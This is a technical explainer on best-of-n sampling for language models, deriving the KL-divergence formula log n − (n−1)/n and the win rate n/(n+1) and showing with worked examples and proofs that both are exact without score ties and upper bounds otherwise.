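# The KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n sampling: the formulas log n − (n−1)/n and n/(n+1)

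## Best-of-n sampling and the two numbers used to describe it

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model answers the same prompt n times, a separate program scores the answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this method to pick the best of up to 512 summaries, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward). *WebGPT* (2021) used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers from a question-answering system that browses the web. "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to software agents, each of which works on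 a task for 12 hours before a checking program picks the best result.

Researchers who study best-of-n sampling often use log n − (n−1)/n for how far selection moves the model's output from where it started, and n/(n+1) for the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary one. Both formulas depend only on n, which makes them convenient but also gives some reason to doubt them.

### Four draws and one answer

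For any given prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over responses, so some answers come up more often than others when it is asked the same question many times. The unmodified model's distribution is the *base policy* (many papers say "reference policy"). A *score* is the number that a grader assigns to a response. The grader may be a checker that runs code against tests, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer.

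*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines best-of-n sampling as drawing n responses independently from the base policy, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. Because the draws are independent, a server with enough capacity can generate all n responses at the same time, though this still takes roughly n times as much computation as generating one.

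This example uses n = 4 and the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The scores below come from a worked example in Lambert, but the responses are invented.

| Draw | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air scatters blue light more than red light. | 0.7 |
| 2 | The sky reflects the color of the sea. | 0.3 |
| 3 | It has to do with sunlight passing through air. | 0.5 |
| 4 | It just looks that way. | 0.2 |

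Best-of-4 returns the first response and discards the other three. Only the order of the scores matters, so the first response would also have been returned with a score of 0.51.

A *tie* is a pair of draws with equal scores. It can occur because the model gave the same response twice or because two different responses got the same score. When draws tie for the highest score, the procedure needs a rule for choosing among them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the procedure as choosing one of the top scorers at random.

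### A new distribution from an unchanged model

The prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" has only two possible answers, and the correct one is "No", since 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose the base policy answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, and the grader gives "No" the higher score. With n = 2, best-of-n sampling returns "Yes" only if both draws are "Yes", which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It returns "No" with the remaining probability, 0.36.

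Best-of-n sampling leaves every weight in the model unchanged, but someone who saw only the returned answers would conclude that a somewhat better model had replaced the old one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats best-of-n as a policy in its own right, which equals the base policy at n = 1 and moves further from it as n grows.

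*BOND* (2024) derives this distribution for the general case, including ties. The probability that best-of-n returns a given response is its base probability times a factor that depends only on n and on how the response's score compares with the scores of other draws. In the example, the factor is 1.8 for "No" and 0.8 for "Yes". It can never exceed n, so a response that the base policy never produces stays at probability zero, although selection can make a rare response common. Since the result is an ordinary probability distribution, one can train a second model to imitate it, and a single draw from that model is then roughly equivalent to the best of n draws from the base policy.

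### KL divergence: how far the output has moved

The usual measure of the distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. Write p(y) for the base policy's probability of response y and q(y) for its probability under the new distribution. Then

KL(q‖p) = sum over y of q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) ).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the *nat*. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, and equals about 1.44 bits.

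For the question about 91, the arithmetic fits in a few lines. "Yes" has gone from 0.8 to 0.64, a ratio of 0.8, whose log is −0.223. "No" has gone from 0.2 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.8, whose log is 0.588. Weighted by the new probabilities, the sum is

0.64 × (−0.223) + 0.36 × 0.588 = 0.069 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the distributions are swapped. Averaging over the base policy's responses instead gives 0.061 nats in this example, a negligible difference, but the difference can be much larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives log n − (n−1)/n for the order used here and n − 1 − log n for the reverse. At n = 64, the first is 3.2 nats and the second is 58.8. From here on, "KL divergence" means the average over best-of-n responses.

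One reason to report the KL divergence, given by Hilton and Gao (2022), writing for OpenAI, is that it measures how much optimization has taken place. In a special case they describe, a sampler takes the first response that falls in some chosen set, and the KL divergence is minus the log of the probability of that set. Waiting for a one-in-a-hundred response therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, whatever the responses are about.

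People also take a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities, and Beirami and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting it small. The evidence comes mostly from training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much of their old skill they lost. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in a toy image-labeling problem and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Both papers compute the divergence with the base policy first, the reverse of the order used here, and both studied models whose weights had changed. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, so the model cannot forget anything in that sense. Its answers can still drift, but these experiments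 are at best indirect evidence of how a given number of nats affects them.

The most practical reason to describe best-of-n with these numbers is to compare it with trained models. The standard plot for comparing alignment methods shows win rate or average score against KL divergence, and best-of-n can be included on it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists six reinforcement learning models at 1.8 to 19.0 nats from their starting points, and a set of best-of-n policies at 1.2 nats (n = 8) to 5.2 nats (n = 512). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists best-of-64 at 3.17 nats and a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries at 0.55 nats. The best-of-n figures in both papers were calculated from the formula log n − (n−1)/n without any sampling, whereas the 0.55 is an estimate from generated texts.

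The value of such a comparison depends on whether a nat means the same thing for both methods, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Hilton and Gao warn that "not all nats are equal." According to the summary of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* on an online forum, reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so KL divergence is an unreliable measure across methods. A reply in the comments under that post explains the choice of KL divergence by saying that earlier work had used it.

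### Win rate and rank: whether the move was an improvement

KL divergence measures how far the output distribution moves, but not whether the responses get better. Always returning the lowest-scoring of n responses could move it just as far. Researchers therefore use a second number to measure how much better the selected responses are.

The average score of the selected response is a good measure for some tasks, but it depends on the units of the score. Wang and colleagues give an example with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. If the top run had scored 90 instead of 9, the expected best of two would jump to 39.5, even though the selection would stay the same. Such a jump might be meaningful for a speed measurement, but it usually isn't for a reward model, because training on comparisons teaches the model which of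 two responses is better without setting a common scale. Jacobson and colleagues point out that raw reward model scores are not comparable from one prompt to the next.

*Win rate* avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a best-of-n response scores higher than one fresh response from the base policy, with a tie counting as one half. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this definition in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prefer win rate to average reward partly because human labelers and judge models supply comparisons in the first place. Because ties count as one half, the base policy's win rate against itself is exactly 0.5, however often its scores tie.

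In the example about 91, best-of-2 wins outright when it returns "No" and the fresh response is "Yes", which has probability 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288. They tie when both responses are "Yes" or both are "No", which has probability 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.584. The win rate is 0.288 plus half of 0.584, or 0.58.

The *rank* of a response is the share of base responses that score no higher than it does. In the example, "Yes" has rank 0.8 and "No" has rank 1. When scores never tie, a response's rank is its chance of beating a fresh draw, and the win rate of best-of-n is the average rank of the responses it returns. Jacobson and colleagues use ranks instead of raw scores so that one setting of their method can work for every prompt. They add that the ranks of base responses spread evenly between 0 and 1 only if the score is continuous, which a pass/fail score is not.

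The formula n/(n+1) assumes that the same score selects the response and decides which response wins, so a high win rate is only as reliable as that score. If a reward model overrates long answers, best-of-n will select long answers and beat the base policy by a wide margin according to that model's scores. Sriraman and Block distinguish a response's true quality from its learned score for this reason. The formula does not predict win rates that come from human judges or from comparison with another model's answers.

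### The formulas and their values

The two formulas are, in full:

- the KL formula: KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy = log n − (n−1)/n
- the win-rate formula: win rate of best-of-n against the base policy = n/(n+1)

| n | KL formula (nats) | Win-rate formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.999 |

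Hilton and Gao remark that the log n in the first formula is what one might guess, since best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. The correction (n−1)/n is never more than one nat. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so large divergences require very many draws. Hilton and Gao put the n for 10 nats at around 60,000. The win rate gets close to its maximum of 1 at much smaller n. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 raises it by less than 1.5 percentage points but adds 2.7 nats to the divergence.

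The formulas depend only on n, so they put best-of-64 at 3.175 nats from the base policy whether the model is writing a poem or answering yes or no. This can't be right in general. For the question about 91, the true values at n = 2 were 0.069 nats and a win rate of 0.58, while the table gives 0.193 and 0.667. Papers cited the KL formula as an equality for years, until proofs appeared that it is only an upper bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) briefly recounts this history. Beirami and colleagues proved that the win-rate formula is also an upper bound. These bounds can be nearly exact or very loose, depending on the scores and the base policy.

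## Scores that never tie: both formulas are exact

Both formulas are exact when two draws from the base policy never get the same score. An image generator nearly meets this condition. Its output is a long list of finely graded numbers, so it almost never produces the same image twice, and a reward model sensitive to small differences will almost never give two images the same score. A language model picks its words from a finite vocabulary, so it always has some chance of producing the same response twice. That chance is tiny for a long essay and large for a yes-or-no question. If we assume there are no tied scores, we can derive both formulas in a few lines.

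### Ranks instead of scores

The calculation uses ranks instead of scores. An image with rank 0.3 scores at least as high as 30% of the generator's images, and those are the images with rank 0.3 or less. So 30% of the images have a rank of at most 0.3. The same reasoning works for any number u between 0 and 1, so a base response has probability u of having a rank of at most u. This means that the rank of a base response is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.

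With ties, the rank would not be uniform. In the question about 91, the only ranks are 0.8 and 1, so the probability that the rank is at most 0.5 is 0, whereas a uniform rank would give 0.5.

Suppose the generator produces n images. The image with the highest score also has the highest rank. Its rank is at most u exactly when all n ranks are at most u, which has probability u^n because the draws are independent. With four images, the chance that the best one comes from the bottom half is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Differentiating u^n gives the probability density of the best rank, n·u^(n−1).

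### How selection changes the probability of a response

The same expression tells us how much more or less likely each response becomes. Take a response y with rank u. For best-of-n to return it, one of the n draws must be y and the other n−1 must all score lower. There are n possibilities for which draw it is, and each of the other draws scores lower with probability u. If p is the base policy and q is the best-of-n distribution, then

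q(y) = p(y) × n·u^(n−1).

(With continuous outputs, p and q are probability densities, but the ratio between them means the same thing.) The factor depends on the response only through its rank:

| Rank of the response | Factor at n = 4 | Factor at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 0.99 | 3.88 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |

At n = 4 the factor passes 1 at a rank of about 0.63, so selection makes responses above that rank more common and the rest rarer. The bottom 63% of the base policy's responses make up only 16% of what best-of-4 returns. At n = 16, selection makes a response more likely only if it is in the top 17%.

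### The KL formula

The KL divergence is the average of the log of this factor, n·u^(n−1), over best-of-n responses. The log is log n + (n−1) × log u, so we only need the average of log u, where u is the rank of the returned response.

Call that best rank M. Its probability of being at most u is u^n, from which it follows that M^n is itself uniform between 0 and 1: M^n is at most v exactly when M is at most v^(1/n), and this has probability v. The log of a uniform number averages −1, since the integral of log v from 0 to 1 is −1. And the log of M^n is n times the log of M, so the log of M averages −1/n. Putting this in gives

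KL divergence = log n + (n−1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats, as in the earlier table.

The first term, log n, would be the divergence if every returned response had rank 1 and so had become n times as likely. The actual ranks are slightly below 1. This gap shrinks as n grows, but the exponent n−1 magnifies its effect, so the correction approaches one nat instead of zero.

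The reverse divergence comes from the same factor, but the average is over ordinary base responses, whose log rank averages −1 instead of −1/n. The log of the factor therefore averages log n − (n−1), and changing the sign gives n − 1 − log n. This grows much faster than the KL formula because the average is over ordinary responses, which best-of-n makes extremely rare.

### Best-of-n compared with keeping the top 1/n

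The density ratio also gives the exact KL divergence of a policy that keeps only the top 1/n of responses. This policy makes each of those responses n times as likely, so its KL divergence is log n. For n = 4, that is 1.386 nats, more than twice the 0.636 nats of best-of-4.

Best-of-n is the less strict of the two. It returns a response from the top 1/n only if at least one of its n draws lands there, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. This is 68% for n = 4 and falls toward 63% as n grows. Otherwise it returns a lower-scoring response, so its output distribution stays closer to the base policy, with a KL divergence that is smaller by (n−1)/n.

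### The win-rate formula

Without ties, the win rate is the average rank u of the returned response. This rank has density n·u^(n−1), so its average is the integral of n·u^n from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1).

The win rate formula can also be proved without calculus. Suppose we draw five images independently from the same generator, give the first four to best-of-4, and compare its pick with the fifth. All five come from one distribution and there are no ties, so each has a 1/5 chance of being the single highest-scoring image. If the fifth scores highest, best-of-4 loses. Otherwise the highest-scoring image is among the first four, so best-of-4 returns it and wins, which happens with probability 4/5. With n + 1 images, the last one scores highest with probability 1/(n+1), so best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1).

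The counting argument for n/(n+1) works only if the same grader selects the best answer and judges the comparison. *WebGPT* compared best-of-64 answers with single answers from the same model. The formula gives a win rate of 64/65, or 98.5%, but the human judges ranked answers differently from the reward model and preferred the best-of-64 answers only 68% of the time.

A sampler that returned the worst of n responses would multiply probabilities by n·(1−u)^(n−1), the mirror image of the factor for best-of-n. Its KL divergence would be the same, log n − (n−1)/n, but its win rate would be 1/(n+1).

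### Why the scale and shape of the scores drop out

Both derivations use only the order of the scores, so the scale and shape of the score distribution don't matter. Suppose one grader's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another's follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most scores are low and a few are very high. Best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.8 with the first grader and from 1 to 2.08 with the second, but in both cases the KL divergence is 0.636 nats and the win rate is 0.8.

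Statisticians have long had a general tool for this kind of result. They call the values of a sorted sample its *order statistics*, and the best score out of n is the largest of them. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh uses a representation that Rényi published in 1953. It turns a sorted sample from an exponential distribution into a sorted sample from any other distribution by passing each value through one fixed function that never reverses their order. If that function is one-to-one, the KL divergence survives the change intact, because relabeling outcomes doesn't affect their probabilities. The divergence for any such score therefore equals the divergence between the largest of n exponential values and a single one, and that is log n − (n−1)/n. (If scores can tie, the function merges some values, and the same argument gives an upper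 bound.)

### What the derivation needs

Mroueh's theorem gives equality when different responses always have different scores, the set of possible responses is infinite, and the cumulative distribution function of the score (the probability of a score at or below each value) is continuous and strictly increasing. These conditions are stronger than necessary, since the derivation above requires only that two independent draws tie with probability zero.

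Both formulas are exact when ties have probability zero, even if the score isn't one-to-one or its cumulative distribution function isn't strictly increasing. For example, a grader that scores images only by average brightness gives many different images the same score. But if brightness has a continuous distribution, two random images have probability zero of matching exactly, so both formulas hold. They also hold if scores vary continuously but fall only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The cumulative distribution function is then flat from 1 to 2, but the gap creates no ties.

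Whether scores tie depends on how they are distributed, so ties can occur even when the set of responses is infinite. If the grader only passes or fails each image, for example, ties are common even though the generator never repeats an image.

### Where the KL formula came from

The KL formula was in use before anyone in this literature stated its conditions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) states in an appendix footnote that the KL divergence can be calculated analytically, and gives the formula without a derivation or conditions. The paper uses it to compare best-of-n with its reinforcement learning models, which were further from the starting model at the same average reward.

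The appendix of *WebGPT* on predicting best-of-n performance estimates a different quantity, the average score of the selected answers under a second reward model that played no part in the selection. It contains no KL formula. The method draws a larger pool of N answers and averages over every possible group of n within it, instead of running best-of-n many times with n new answers each time. This takes little computation once the answers are sorted by their original score. The answer in place i, counting from the bottom, is the best of its group in (i−1 choose n−1) of the (N choose n) possible groups, so its score under the second model gets that fraction as its weight.

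These weights are the finite version of the density ratio. With 100 answers and n = 4, the answer ranked 70th from the bottom gets a weight of 0.0134. The density ratio at 0.7 is 4 × 0.7^3, which gives 0.0137 when divided by 100. The top answer gets a weight of exactly 4/100.

In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Hilton and Gao presented the KL formula as exact, provided there are no point masses (single values with positive probability). The same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the formula to place best-of-n on the plots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

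Beirami and colleagues nevertheless write that Hilton and Gao left an assumption implicit. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different assumptions. The post's condition makes the formula exact, but a language model cannot meet it, since every response it can produce has positive probability. Anyone who applies the formula to text must also assume that each response is so unlikely that n draws will rarely include a repeat, which is the assumption Beirami and colleagues mean. They list six works that state the formula as an equality, from the 2020 summarization paper onward, including the post.

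Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove both formulas in one theorem and credit Hilton for the KL part. They assume that the base distribution is continuous and that different responses always get different scores. Their proof covers a whole family of policies, each of which multiplies the base probability of a response by some increasing function f of its rank and then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For any such policy, with all integrals running from 0 to 1,

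- win rate = ∫ u·f(u) du / ∫ f(u) du
- KL divergence = ∫ f(u)·log f(u) du / ∫ f(u) du − log ∫ f(u) du

Setting f(u) = n·u^(n−1) gives the two formulas for best-of-n. A function that is 1 for the top 1/n of ranks and 0 below gives log n, the divergence of the stricter policy above. These expressions don't depend on the prompt, so under their assumptions the results hold for each prompt and for the average over any set of prompts.

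Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's responses are discrete, but argue that this hardly matters in practice. Because the responses are discrete, the cumulative distribution of the rank is a step function instead of a straight line. They measure the difference by the area between the two, which is half the sum of the squared response probabilities. As the probability of the most likely response approaches zero, so does this area, and the true KL divergence and win rate approach the values given by the formulas.

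For a thousand equally likely responses, the area is 0.0005, out of a maximum of 0.5. The argument is convincing for prompts that call for long answers, provided that the reward model gives every response a different score, which the paper also assumes here. It fails for short answers, such as those to the question about 91, where the area is 0.34.

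## Two equally likely answers: the KL formula is only an upper bound

The simplest case in which draws tie is a question with two possible answers. Beirami and colleagues use it as their first example: a model outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and 1 scores higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2^(−n). Otherwise it returns 1. Putting these two probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives

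KL divergence = log 2 − h(2^(−n)),

where h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x) is the *binary entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is when one of two answers has probability x. It equals log 2 for a fair coin and approaches zero as one answer becomes certain. The KL divergence therefore starts at zero for n = 1 and rises toward log 2, or 0.693 nats.

| n | True KL divergence (nats) | KL formula (nats) |
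|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 |

By n = 16 the output has practically stopped changing, because best-of-n already returns 1 almost every time, but the formula keeps growing without limit. No policy can have a KL divergence of more than log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats from this model. A policy reaches that maximum by always returning the same answer, which doubles that answer's probability. The formula gives 0.809 at n = 5, so from there on it exceeds the largest divergence possible for this model.

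The earlier derivation fails here because it multiplies the base probability of a response with rank u by n·u^(n−1). At n = 4, the answer 0 has rank 0.5 and a factor of 0.5, while the answer 1 has rank 1 and a factor of 4. Multiplying these factors by the base probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.25 and 2, which add up to 2.25 instead of 1. The derivation assumed that one draw is the returned response and the other n−1 score lower. Four coin flips often include several 1s, and the derivation counts each of those outcomes more than once.

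### The exact probability of each response

The correct probability for each response y depends on its rank, F(y), and on F⁻(y), the chance that a base draw scores strictly lower than y. As long as different responses have different scores, F(y) − F⁻(y) equals p(y), the base probability of y.

All n draws score at most as high as y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. Best-of-n returns y when the first of these happens and the second doesn't, so

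q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Beirami and colleagues prove this with a picture that also explains the bound. They lay the possible responses end to end along a line from 0 to 1, lowest score first, and give each one a length equal to its base probability, so response y occupies the interval from F⁻(y) to F(y). A uniformly random point lands in that interval with probability p(y), so picking a point and reading off its response is the same as drawing from the base policy. With n random points, best-of-n returns the response whose interval contains the highest point, because that is the highest-scoring of the n sampled responses.

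That highest point has the same distribution as the best rank in the case without ties. Its density at v is n·v^(n−1), and its KL divergence from a single uniform point is log n − (n−1)/n. So the KL formula is exact for the distribution of the point. But the user sees only the response that the point corresponds to, and many different points give the same response.

In this picture, the correct factor for each response is the average of n·v^(n−1) over its interval. For the two equally likely answers at n = 4, the averages are 0.125 and 1.875, and the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

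*BOND* contains a different derivation, which considers the draw at which y first appears. If that is draw i, the i−1 earlier draws must score strictly lower than y, and the n−i later ones may score at most as high. Adding up the cases gives p(y) times the sum

F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1),

which is F^n − (F⁻)^n in factored form. For "No" in the question about 91, with n = 2, the sum is 1 + 0.8, which is the factor of 1.8 found earlier.

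The expression F^n − (F⁻)^n also gives a distribution when n isn't a whole number. Best-of-n sampling can't be run with n = 2.5, but a second model can learn to imitate the distribution for that value. Beirami and colleagues note that work on imitating best-of-n uses this extension.

### The bound, one interval at a time

To compare the two divergences, take a single response whose interval runs from a to b. The highest point lands there with probability b^n − a^n, so the response contributes

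(b^n − a^n) × log( (b^n − a^n) / (b − a) )

to the true KL divergence. The same stretch of the line contributes the integral of n·v^(n−1) × log(n·v^(n−1)) from a to b to the KL formula.

The second contribution is at least as large as the first, for the following reason. At any point v in the interval, the factor n·v^(n−1) is the product of two things: the average factor over the interval, and the ratio between the highest point's density *within* the interval and a uniform density there. Taking logs turns the product into a sum. The log of the average factor gives the contribution to the true KL divergence. The log of the ratio, averaged over the highest point, gives a KL divergence of its own, between where the highest point falls inside the interval and where a uniform point would. So the formula's contribution exceeds the true one by

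loss = (b^n − a^n) × KL(highest point within the interval ‖ uniform point within the interval).

A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is the loss. Adding up all the intervals turns the integrals into one integral from 0 to 1, whose value is log n − (n−1)/n. This proves that the true KL divergence is at most the KL formula, which is Theorem 3.1 of Beirami and colleagues. Since it holds for every prompt, it also holds for the average over any set of prompts. They also give the loss in closed form. With p = b − a for the response's base probability and q = b^n − a^n for its probability under best-of-n, it equals

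q·log(n·p/q) − (n−1)·( q/n + a^n·log a − b^n·log b ).

Another of their examples, a model with three possible outputs of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, shows where the losses arise. Here are the values for n = 4:

| Response | Interval | Probability under best-of-4 | Factor | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 to 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.648 | 1.08 | 0.184 |
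| Best | 0.9 to 1 | 0.344 | 3.44 | 0.001 |

The true KL divergence is 0.445 nats and the formula gives 0.636, so the gap is 0.191 nats. Nearly all of it comes from the middle response, whose interval is wide. Within that interval, the highest of four points is much more likely to fall near 0.9 than near 0.3. The best response is returned about a third of the time but adds almost nothing to the gap, because its interval is so narrow that the density hardly varies across it. The worst response always adds F^n times the KL formula, because when all n points land in the lowest interval, they are uniform there, and the highest of them is again the best of n uniform points.

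With two equally likely answers and a large n, almost the whole gap comes from the top interval. The highest of 64 points averages 0.985, while the interval for the answer 1 starts at 0.5. As n increases, the highest point moves closer to 1, which increases the formula's value even though the answer stays the same.

The gap is thus the average, over returned responses, of the divergence lost inside their intervals. When n is at least 2, the density n·v^(n−1) increases along the whole line, so it is not uniform within any interval of positive length. Every response with positive probability therefore adds to the gap, which is zero only when no response has positive probability. A language model gives some responses positive probability, so it always has a gap, though the gap may be far too small to matter.

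The formula can be inexact even when there are infinitely many possible responses. Suppose a safety filter replaces 20% of an image generator's output with the same black square, which scores lowest, and the other images never repeat. At n = 4, the black square alone makes the formula exceed the true KL divergence by 0.2^4 × 0.636, or about 0.001 nats.

Beirami and colleagues assume that the model has finitely many possible responses and that no two have the same score. They call these assumptions "fairly non-restrictive." The first holds for a language model with a length limit, but the second is more doubtful. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh calls it a strong assumption that usually fails in practice.

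### A second proof: processing cannot increase the divergence

Mroueh's own proof relies on the *data processing inequality*. If draws from two distributions go through the same procedure, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is never larger than the divergence between the original ones. The procedure may round, merge or relabel the values, or add randomness. Processing a draw cannot add evidence about which distribution it came from.

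Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. Its KL divergence from a fair die is 0.294 nats. If an observer learns only whether the roll was odd or even, the divergence drops to 0.082 nats, because "even" mixes the favored six with two and four. If the observer learns only whether the roll was a six, the divergence stays at 0.294 nats. Each die is equally likely to land on any of the other five numbers, so knowing which of them came up doesn't help tell the dice apart.

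Mroueh starts from the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. With a mean of 1, the waiting time is at most x with probability 1 − e^(−x), and the longest of n independent waiting times is at most x with probability (1 − e^(−x))^n. The density of the longest time divided by the density of a single one is n·(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1). With u = 1 − e^(−x), this is the familiar n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence between the longest of n waiting times and a single one is log n − (n−1)/n.

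The rest of the proof turns waiting times into responses in two steps. First, the order-preserving function from the case without ties converts waiting times into scores, so the longest of n becomes the best of n. The second step converts the score into a response. Both steps treat the single value and the best value in the same way, so by the data processing inequality the divergence cannot increase.

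For two equally likely answers, the function maps every waiting time below log 2 to the score of answer 0 and every longer one to the score of answer 1. Merging the waiting times reduces the divergence. The argument would also work with uniform points on a line instead of exponential variables. The interval proof gives the same inequality, with the divergence lost in merging written out.

The data processing inequality doesn't require a finite set of responses, so the bound also covers image generators and language models without a length limit. The bound also holds when different responses share a score, provided that the same random rule can turn a score back into a response for both policies.

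### Bounds for other divergences

The same method bounds many other measures of how far one distribution is from another. An *f-divergence* is the average, over base responses, of f(q(y)/p(y)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (A function is convex if its graph never bends downward.) Choosing f(x) = x·log x gives the KL divergence. The data processing inequality holds for all f-divergences, so the value for best-of-n is at most the integral of f(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1. Mroueh and co-author Nitsure also state the result for every f-divergence in the version they presented at ICLR 2026 under the same title.

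The following table compares three of these bounds with the true values for two equally likely answers:

| Divergence | Bound | n = 4: bound | n = 4: two answers | n = 16: bound | n = 16: two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) × (n−1)/n | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.779 | 0.500 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.286 | 0.766 | 7.258 | 1.000 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | n − 1 − log n | 1.614 | 0.725 | 12.227 | 4.852 |

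*Total variation*, the easiest of the three to interpret, is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions. Best-of-4 changes the frequency of any property of a response, such as containing a factual error or running past 100 words, by at most 47 percentage points. Mroueh uses this bound to calculate the most harm an inaccurate reward model can do. If the score is within ε of the true quality for every response, the average gain in score and the average gain in true quality differ by at most 2ε times the total variation.

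The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the factor and 1. In the two-answer case it is bounded, like the KL divergence, because the better answer's probability can at most double. The reverse KL divergence grows without bound as n increases, because each additional draw makes the answer 0 less likely.

The total variation bound can also be exact when the KL bound is not. At n = 2 the total variation bound is 0.25, and the two-answer model reaches it, even though both answers have positive probability. Total variation is the total probability gained by the responses that become more common. With two random points, the factor 2v passes 1 at v = 0.5, which is the boundary between the two answers. Merging the points within each interval therefore doesn't mix gains with losses, so the total stays the same.

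### The same limit for every rule that picks one of n draws

Both published proofs are about returning the highest-scoring draw. A short argument shows that log n − (n−1)/n is also an upper bound for any other way of choosing among the n draws, such as returning the most common answer, the shortest one, or a random draw weighted toward high scores.

Let A be any set of responses, and let P(A) be its probability under the base policy. A rule that returns one of n independent draws can return a member of A only if at least one draw is in A. Its output therefore lies in A with probability at most

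1 − (1 − P(A))^n.

Best-of-n reaches this limit when A contains the top-scoring responses. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) applies this case to a sampler with a perfect grader, which returns the correct answer whenever at least one draw is correct. If a single draw is correct 10% of the time, the sampler succeeds 34% of the time with 4 draws and 81% with 16, the highest rates possible for any method of choosing among the same draws.

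To get from sets to the KL divergence, we first assume that the number of possible responses is finite. We again arrange them along the line from 0 to 1, but now in increasing order of the rule's own factor q(y)/p(y). Let g(v) be the factor at point v. Then g is a density on the line, and the rule's KL divergence is the average of log g(v) over points drawn from g.

For any t between 0 and 1, the density g puts at most 1 − t^n of its probability above t. At a boundary between two responses, this follows from the inequality for sets, with A as the set of responses above t. Between boundaries, the probability above t is linear in t and 1 − t^n is concave, so the bound holds there too.

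But 1 − t^n is also the probability that the highest of n uniform points lies above t. So the highest point is at least as likely to exceed any given t as a point drawn from g. The result now follows in two steps:

1. Since log g(v) never decreases along the line, its average over the highest of n points is at least as large as its average over points drawn from g, which is the rule's KL divergence.
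2. The average of log g(v) over the highest point is at most the average of log(n·v^(n−1)) over the same point, because the difference between the two is itself a KL divergence and so cannot be negative.

The average of log(n·v^(n−1)) over the highest point is log n − (n−1)/n, so the rule's KL divergence can't exceed the KL formula. For an infinite set of responses, the KL divergence is the least upper bound of its values over all ways of sorting the responses into finitely many groups. The argument applies to each grouping, so the bound also holds for infinite sets. The argument doesn't use scores, so it also covers a best-of-n sampler that breaks ties in an unusual way, such as by returning the longest top-scoring response.

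Best-of-n without ties reaches the formula because it meets the set inequality with equality for top-scoring sets of every size. In this sense, no rule that chooses among n draws concentrates probability more. The general theorem behind these two steps, Karamata's inequality, applies to every convex function, so the bounds on total variation, chi-squared and reverse KL divergence also hold for every rule that chooses among n draws.

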